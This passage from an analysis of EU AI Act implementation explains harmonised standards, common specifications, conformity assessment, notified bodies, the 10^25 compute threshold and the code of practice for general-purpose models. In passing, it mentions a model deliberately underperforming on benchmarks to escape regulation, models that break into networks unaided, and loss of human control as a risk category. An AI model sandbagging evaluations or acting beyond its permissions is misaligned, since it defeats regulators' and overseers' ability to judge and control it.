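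CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the European stakeholder organisations, and pointed out that the enquiry remained open to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of a single shortcut in an emergency, but it is less convincing for the whole package, because the small group reduces influence before the enquiry and the missing vote reduces it afterwards. The standards organisations were not alone in putting speed first. In late 2025 the Commission was also pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

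### Common specifications

If standards fail, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications. A system that follows them has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

The Commission must first have requested a standard. One of four things must then have gone wrong:

- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
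- The organisations missed the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

The Commission then informs the committee of member states that oversees standardisation, and consults the Advisory Forum on the draft specifications before adopting them as an implementing act. A provider may choose another technical solution, but must justify that it is at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard later covers the same requirements and its reference appears in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

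For most of the ten subjects, the first part of the test is met because the August 2026 deadline has passed without a standard. Whether the second part is met is doubtful as long as CEN and CENELEC can point to nearly finished drafts, and the act does not define a "reasonable period". Under its preamble, common specifications are an exceptional fallback, and the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. JTC 21's secretariat gives complexity as one of the main reasons for the delay.

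There are practical reasons to treat common specifications as a last resort. The AI Office's small technical staff already has companies to supervise, while JTC 21 can draw on people who build and test these systems every day. If the Commission had to repeal its specifications a year later, companies would also have to adapt twice.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce but creates no presumption of conformity. The AI Omnibus has since given the Commission more time to decide, because the need will not become pressing until closer to December 2027. If there is still no standard on bias by mid-2027, the case for common specifications will be much stronger, but companies may get them too late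 to use.

Common specifications have a clear advantage over standards because a public institution writes them, governments vote on them and anyone can read them free of charge. This matters because many critics object less to the content of the AI standards than to the way private organisations produce them.

### Private organisations and fundamental rights

A standard on bias may have to settle questions of fundamental rights that technical tests cannot answer. If it called for tests by sex and age but left out disability, a company could follow it without testing for bias against disabled applicants and still be presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. An authority could challenge the company but would have to prove its case, and the people affected would have had no vote on the standard.

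EN 18286 raises this problem only slightly, because it regulates procedures and lets providers choose their own tests. But without a standard, the company makes the choice until an authority or a court corrects it, and a company is no more democratic than a committee. Whether JTC 21 should make such choices will be a harder question for the standards on bias and data.

The Court of Justice has dealt with the legal status of standards twice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed rock that damaged a building in Dublin. The dispute depended on a harmonised standard, and the Court held that such a standard is part of EU law, although a private organisation wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the result before publication.

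Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards, and the Commission refused, mainly to protect copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling should also cover EN 18286. A rejected job applicant can ask the Commission for the standard, instead of buying it, to find out what procedures the maker of a hiring tool should have had.

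Neither judgment settles whether the public may see how a standard was written. The European Commission argues that a draft is not part of EU law until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, considered the question important but agreed that the Court had not decided it.

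#### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI standards and that the biggest technology firms have too many seats. It wanted the experts' employers and clients published, along with minutes and working documents.

The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, more than half of the experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

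This is weak evidence against the complaint. The figure combines four very different groups, so readers cannot tell from it how many people speak for consumers or workers. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in industry. The questionnaire also relied on self-reporting, and the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics. Above all, a headcount does not measure influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text between meetings, while a university researcher may manage to attend only one in three.

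Outsiders cannot easily find out who employs JTC 21's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national organisation appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the code of conduct restricts experts from revealing one another's affiliations. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for affiliations, agendas and minutes, the Commission answered that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. However, five officials from the AI Office's compliance unit have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform, so the Commission can follow the work without acquiring documents that the public could request.

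The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. These reasons justify a strong presence for industry, but not keeping that presence secret.

#### Seats for civil society

The EU funds four European organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be absent from standardisation. Their legal basis is Annex III to the standardisation regulation, not Annex III to the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. The amounts below are annual averages for their work on all standards, including those for AI.

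| Organisation | Represents | EU funding a year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | EUR 1.65 million | Leads the group that wrote EN 18286 |
| ANEC | Consumers | EUR 1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | EUR 833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Trade unions | EUR 366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

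According to a CEN-CENELEC presentation (2026), these organisations sit in working groups as experts, attend the committee as observers and may comment at both the enquiry and the Formal Vote. But they cannot vote. Other groups take part too, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, which has direct experience of discrimination cases.

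The funding answers the criticism that civil society has no place in the process, since ANEC could hardly staff five working groups without it. But the sums are small for organisations that have to cover everything from toys to machinery, and the largest goes to a body that represents businesses. The Commission's own evaluation found that the four organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

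#### National votes and the Commission's control

Defenders of the system can also point out that, since a 2022 amendment to the standardisation regulation, only national standards organisations may decide whether to accept a Commission request and adopt the resulting standard. A multinational company cannot vote in its own name. However, many of these organisations are private associations, and citizens who dislike how one of them voted cannot vote out its leaders.

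The Commission's review is a better safeguard, because a public institution takes the decision and must defend it in court. The fundamental rights condition in Article 41 gives the Commission more leverage by letting it threaten to replace a standard that neglects those rights. Yet the Commission insists that it may not interfere with technical content if a standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law. The choice of groups for a bias test is both a technical and a legal matter, so the reviewers will have to decide how far their power extends. They will do so under pressure, because refusing a late standard would leave companies without one to follow.

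#### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a list of questions and a demand to inspect documents. In April 2026 she wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the drafting and tries to include different groups. She remained concerned about secrecy, and asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to make the standards organisations more open.

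The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). The Commission had therefore not failed in its duties under the existing rules. Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

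The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions, but it could easily do so by making publication of experts' affiliations and minutes a condition of its next standardisation request, just as it already requires reports on participation. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but they would then risk the Commission adopting common specifications instead.

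## How AI systems are checked before they reach the market

Before the Spanish firm can sell its hiring tool, it must show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements, whether or not JTC 21 has finished the standards. Article 43 determines whether the firm may do this conformity assessment itself or must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved.

Article 43 of the AI Act, which covers conformity assessment, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus delayed the requirement, so no company needs an assessment until December 2027 at the earliest. The requirement does not cover general-purpose models, so a hiring tool built on a GPT model will need an assessment but the model itself will not.

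### Which route a provider must take

A provider can work out its route in four steps:

1. If the system is not high-risk, it needs no conformity assessment.
2. If the system is covered by one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in that law, with the AI requirements added. This applies even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
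3. If it is a biometric system listed in Annex III, the provider may check it alone only if it has applied published harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must check it.
4. For every other use in Annex III, including hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring, the provider does the check itself.

Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I. The AI Act sets no procedure for checking them and leaves this to the laws that govern those products.

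### A hiring tool: the maker checks alone

The Spanish firm follows the procedure in Annex VI, which the act calls internal control. Its staff check that the firm's quality management system satisfies Article 17. They then check the technical documentation against the act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. They also confirm that they developed the tool, and plan to monitor it after sale, as the documentation describes.

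Nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the tool goes on sale, and Annex VI does not require the people who do the check to be independent of those who built the tool. The firm may use this procedure even if it follows no harmonised standard.

The firm also needs information about the GPT model, which it did not train. Article 25 requires the firm and OpenAI to agree in writing on what information and technical access OpenAI will provide. Under a change the European Union made in the AI Omnibus, a breach of this duty can now be fined.

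### Facial recognition: the standards decide

A company might sell a system that searches an airport's camera footage for people on a watch list. Under the act, this is remote biometric identification, because the system identifies people without their active involvement. A gate that compares a traveller with her own passport photo does not fall into this category.

If the company has applied published standards covering all the requirements, it can choose between internal control and an outside check by a notified body. It might pay for the outside check because a customer, such as an airport, may want to see a certificate. If it has applied only some of the standards, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the outside check is compulsory for the restricted part.

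Following EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far, is not enough to avoid an outside check. Unless the Commission accepts more standards or writes common specifications by December 2027, every company selling a new system of this kind will need a notified body to check it. The late standards therefore lead to more outside checking, which companies can avoid by following the standards once they are in place.

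Annex VII, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, sets out the procedure for assessment by an outside body. The company chooses a notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another. The notified body first assesses the quality management system, then the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data if needed. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking the system. A company that built its system on another company's model may be unable to provide this access unless its agreement with the supplier allows it.

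If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years. If the training data are inadequate, the company must retrain the system before applying again. A company could take a rejected system to a second notified body, but these bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits. It may also visit the places where the company develops the system and test the system again.

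Two groups of systems follow a variation of Annex VII:

- If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This keeps a private certifier away from police systems, but the same authority would later have to investigate complaints about a product it had approved.
- If the AI Office supervises the system, for instance because the company also made the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission is responsible for the outside check. It must delegate the work to a notified body, which the company pays directly, and can withdraw the delegation at once if the body does the job badly.

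### A heart monitor: the product's own procedure

Timelex's *Navigating Compliance Considerations Under the AI Act for AI-Driven Medical Devices*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a heart-monitor algorithm that raises an alert when readings are abnormal. The algorithm is a safety component, so it is high-risk under the AI Act if the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body to check the monitor. That notified body then checks the AI requirements as part of the same assessment.

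This avoids checking the same product twice, but the older product laws use very different procedures. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped them all in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* and found that few resemble Annex VII and several involve no audit of how the company works. They argue that examining the product once is inconclusive for AI, because a system may change as it learns or behave in ways its makers cannot predict, so an assessor also needs to know how the company would notice a problem and respond.

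Under the original act, an AI product could pass without such an audit if the law covering that type of product did not require one. The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal added the audit but dropped the examination of the data and the system. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only replace one gap with another. The final text requires both the audit and the examination, as well as continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

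Another gap in the legislation concerns custom-made medical software. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices only if a notified body must check them, and the Medical Devices Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from that check. Custom-made software that informs a treatment decision can belong to the highest risk class for devices, because a mistake might kill the patient. Yet its maker doesn't need a notified body's approval, so none of the high-risk rules apply. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. Other parts of medical device law still cover such software, but they were not written to address biased data or declining accuracy.

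Some product laws, including the one for toys, let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows the product's harmonised standards. Under the AI Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a toy with a high-risk AI component needs an outside check even if the rest of the toy follows its own standards.

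### The papers each system needs

| | Hiring tool | Airport facial recognition | AI in a heart monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, combined with the device's |
| EU declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes | One declaration for both laws |
| CE marking | Yes | Yes, with the notified body's number if one took part | Yes, with the notified body's number |
| Entry in the EU's AI database | Yes | Yes, in a non-public section if used by police | No |
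| Certificate | No | Only from a notified body, for up to four years | Yes, for up to five years |

The technical documentation is the main evidence for any later inspection. Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, such as the Spanish firm with 400 employees, may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

The provider states in the declaration of conformity that the system meets the requirements, and takes responsibility for its compliance. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years. For software, the provider shows a digital CE marking in the interface or through a machine-readable code.

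A rejected job applicant could look up the hiring tool in the database and find its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. She would not find the results of the bias tests, because providers do not have to submit them. A public authority that uses such a tool must also register its use, but a private bank does not have to.

None of these documents protects the provider from a claim for damages. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a system can pass its conformity assessment and still fail to meet mandatory safety requirements.

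### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that an authority "notifies" a certifier by officially telling the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the certifier.

The certifier applies to the notifying authority in the country where it is established and specifies which kinds of AI it wants to assess, using a list of codes that the AI Omnibus added. To certify the airport system, it would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably also the one for AI that processes images and video. Generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents have separate codes, which should prevent a laboratory that knows only medical images from certifying a chatbot.

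Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with a financial interest in the system. Neither its managers nor its assessors may help design or sell high-risk AI, or consult on it. The body needs liability insurance, and permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI, their data and the legal requirements. If the provider agrees, the body may subcontract work, but it remains responsible for the result.

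Most certifiers prove their competence with a certificate from the national accreditation body, but those without one can submit other evidence. For assessments under Annex VII, the European association of national accreditation bodies recommends accreditation under EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products.

The officials in the notifying authority who assess an applicant are not allowed to make the final decision. Once the authority has notified the body, the Commission and the other countries have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it is not. The body can start work if no one objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

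#### Bodies already approved for other products

Many organisations already certify lifts or medical devices. Under the AI Omnibus, they can seek approval under both the AI Act and the product law through a single application and assessment, if the product law provides for this. One AI Act approval then covers all the product laws for which the organisation is approved.

They can also start checking AI in those products before they have the new designation, if an authority has already assessed their independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

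The law is unclear about what happens after that date. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply and would help only manufacturers who have their products checked early. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but does not say that the power ends. Authorities should follow the article and let a body continue while they decide on its application. Otherwise, a delay at a notifying authority could stop a competent body from working in the months when manufacturers need it most.

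The AI Omnibus took machinery out of this procedure, but the machinery regulation already requires an outside check by a notified body for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, such as software that learns when to stop a robot arm. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

#### How many there are

The Commission must publish a current list of the bodies notified under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 35*). It is unclear how many bodies are on the list, but the number is probably small, because a country has to appoint a notifying authority before it can notify any bodies. The trade report *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* (Medtech Insight) found that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers for AI in medical devices. Brinsa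 (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, noted that the Commission's list of national contacts, updated on 7 September, still showed several countries without a designated authority.

The shortage has few consequences yet. But a company planning to sell a facial recognition system in December 2027 would need a notified body well before then, because the assessor needs time to examine the data, run tests and perhaps wait for retraining.

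### What regulators can do about a bad check

A notifying authority must investigate if it suspects that a body has become careless or lost its independence. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, and the body then has ten days to inform its customers. The authority must also review the certificates the body has issued and have it suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

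After an assessment body's designation is withdrawn, the certificates it properly issued normally remain valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another body takes over responsibility. This protects companies that did nothing wrong, but only if another body has the staff to take on the work.

The Commission can also investigate a notified body. If it finds that the body does not meet the conditions for its designation and the member state does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them, so without this power the least strict notifying authority could set the standard for the whole EU.

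#### Emergencies

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. After a flood, for instance, the authority could permit a new system that sorts emergency calls. It must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, so it has to do a quick version of the check that the maker has not finished. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

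In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced, though discarding a face match does not undo an arrest that followed from it. For AI in regulated products, only the exceptions in the law covering those products apply.

#### Changes after the first check

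A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. If the Spanish firm replaces the GPT model in its tool with a newer one, the rankings may change, and the firm would probably have to repeat the assessment. Changes that a system makes as it continues to learn do not count if the provider defined them in advance and documented them.

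The notified body decides whether a change to a certified system requires a new assessment, but the Spanish firm makes that decision for its own system and has an incentive to call a change minor. A market surveillance authority can overrule the firm only if it learns of the change.

### Whether makers should check their own systems

Annex III covers eight areas, and in seven of them the maker does the check alone. A firm that wants to launch a hiring tool before its competitors is therefore the only judge of whether its bias tests are good enough. Jacobs and colleagues add that this internal control requires only one assessment, whereas Annex VII requires repeated audits. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside certifiers and so has an interest in more outside checking, but their description of the two procedures is accurate.

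Defenders of self-assessment can point out that there are too few qualified certifiers. The shortage has been serious for medical devices. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new Medical Devices Regulation and the certifiers, called notified bodies, had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadline. The EU then moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. If every hiring tool and credit scorer needed a certificate, small firms could wait a long time to sell a harmless product.

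The comparison overstates the problem for AI, because much of the medical backlog consisted of devices already on sale that needed new certificates, while most AI systems already on sale will not need an assessment at first.

Outside checks can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. The Court held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to do either unless there was evidence that something was wrong.

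The EU has since required unannounced audits of manufacturers whose medical devices need this kind of certification. Annex VII of the AI Act requires only "periodic" audits, so a certifier could again announce every visit. The provider also chooses and pays its certifier. Legal scholars have criticised this because a strict certifier may lose customers.

The other defence of self-assessment is that market surveillance can correct mistakes later, but surveillance is a weaker substitute for an outside check in hiring than for many physical products. It works best when people notice the harm. If a heart monitor fails to raise an alert, the patient or the family has reason to complain. A job applicant whom a hiring tool ranks too low usually sees only a rejection and cannot compare her score with anyone else's. Thousands of people may lose job opportunities before an authority discovers the pattern,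 and withdrawing the tool will not restore those opportunities.

The scarcity of notified bodies is a good reason to begin with self-assessment in 2027, but that reason will weaken as more bodies qualify. Article 43 already allows the Commission, by delegated act, to update Annexes VI and VII for technical progress or to extend all or part of the outside assessment procedure to the other seven areas. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

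The power to extend only part of Annex VII is the most useful one for hiring tools. The Commission could, for example, require a notified body to examine the data and repeat the bias tests, and leave the rest of the assessment to the maker. This would take less of the notified body's time than a full assessment and would still check for bias, the fault that applicants are least able to detect. To justify this requirement, the Commission would need to know how often self-assessed tools are faulty, and national authorities can only begin to collect that evidence once the high-risk rules apply.

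## Codes of practice, guidelines and thresholds for the most capable models

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act mostly describe each of the providers' duties in only a sentence or two. Two documents from July 2025 give more detail. The Commission's guidelines explain which companies and models the duties cover, and a code of practice describes how to comply.

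### The 10^25 threshold

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers).

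The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula that works for many large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model is trained on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

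Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model of the same size would cross it after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. The guidelines' example uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

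The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

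The Commission uses a much lower figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative test is whether the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the draft guidelines set the figure ten times lower. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing power went into it.

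### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

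The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them, and the extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to be dangerous even with good filters, and the provider has to keep managing the risk.

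The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A provider training a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could have a good argument in 2027 that would have failed in 2024. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still classify its model as having systemic risk. Article 52, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces, also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to spot a company that failed to notify.

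### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It must conclude, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under Annex XIII, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

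The European Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model that can break into corporate networks unaided. The presumption would not apply, but the Commission would have a strong case for designating the model. If it did so, the company could ask for a reassessment after six months and would need to give reasons that had arisen since the decision.

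### Why compute is a disputed measure

The case for using compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. Compute also reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and increasing either tends to improve performance.

But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Distillation lets a small model learn from a large one whose training does not count towards the small model's total. Many recent models also solve harder problems when given more computing time to reason, but the threshold does not count computation after release. An inefficient developer, meanwhile, can cross 10^25 operations with a mediocre model and then has to argue that it should not be classed among the most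 capable. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Because providers declare the figure themselves, outsiders struggle to check it.

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, or add benchmarks, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still sets the threshold at 10^25. Raising it would exempt companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but also more of the efficient models that critics worry about. Lowering it would do the reverse. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a developer could avoid the duties by making its model underperform on them. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre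 has published six reports on the capabilities, categorisation and risks of these models, which give officials some material for a better test.

For now, the threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies must contact the regulator first. Because it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, the AI Office will have to find dangerous small models itself.

### What the guidelines settle

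The guidelines address many cases where it is unclear who the provider is. If a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, but another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product there, that firm becomes the model's provider.

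The guidelines also cover when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider themselves. The general test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens of legal text would use about 2.4 × 10^23, less than 1% of the original compute, so Meta would remain the only provider. If the start-up could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it would compare its own compute with a third of the 10^25 threshold, and would still be far below it.

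The one-third rule protects small firms from duties they could not perform, but it is a poor guide to risk. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little retraining, which may change the risk more than a huge training run on harmless data. The Commission can still apply the general test then, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It expects few modifications to reach that figure at present.

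Providers of open-source models have lighter duties unless the models carry systemic risk. They need not prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if people can reach it only through the provider's own website and that website charges for access or carries paid advertisements.

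The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The Court of Justice has held that an EU institution must give good reasons for departing from its own published guidelines, so a start-up that relies on the one-third rule has some protection.

The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when necessary. When it announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it still listed them without mentioning a new version. The AI Office has published answers to common questions, some on compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. One passage of the guidelines is out of date because it still mentions the Commission's former power to give a code of practice general validity.

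### Who wrote the code of practice

Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice but did not specify who would draft it. The Office issued an open call in the summer of 2024 and chose chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence from the companies, while seeking a balance of gender and geography. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model providers, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups.

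They worked in four groups. In one, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the work on transparency, and the law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led the work on copyright. The chairs of the other three groups wrote the chapter on safety and security: Matthias Samwald for risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for technical safeguards, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake for governance.

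The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and took comments on each. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, 2025) gave participants until 15 January to respond, and still attached performance indicators to the commitments. The final code has no such indicators, and it has 10 safety commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The shorter list could be just as demanding if the drafters merged items.

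The act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate for showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Since the AI Omnibus, the Commission makes this assessment itself and must publish the result.

### The chapters on transparency and copyright

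The first two chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures for signatories to the transparency chapter: completing a Model Documentation Form and keeping it up to date, giving relevant information to the AI Office and to firms that build on the model, and maintaining the quality and security of those records.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories write and apply a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Their software for collecting text from the web must not get around paywalls and must obey machine-readable notices from owners who do not want their work used for training. Signatories also take steps to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and give copyright owners a contact point for complaints, including those who have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model.

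### The duties on safety and security, in order

The third chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Most of it follows the order in which a company would do the work (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

#### The framework

Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. The framework must include a forecast of when one of the company's models will exceed the highest level of risk that any of them has reached so far.

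The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If OpenAI notified the Commission about a model on 1 March, it would have to complete the framework by 29 March, even if it planned to release the model in the autumn.

Signatories reassess the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One such reason given in the chapter is a serious incident or near miss involving the company's own models "or similar models". The break-in at Hugging Face should therefore have led OpenAI to reassess its framework. Google and other signatories with comparable agents arguably had to consider doing the same.

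#### Identifying and analysing risks

The company must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, and write scenarios describing how each could cause harm.

Signatories then test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. They estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". After release, they keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

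#### Deciding what is acceptable

For each of the four main risks, the company defines measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one level must be beyond the current model's abilities. For cyberattacks, one level might be finding known flaws in software, and the next might be breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The company describes in advance which safeguards it would need at each level, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

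If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This is the most important commitment in the chapter, but the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute the company's reasoning, but the code sets no single risk limit for all models.

#### Safeguards

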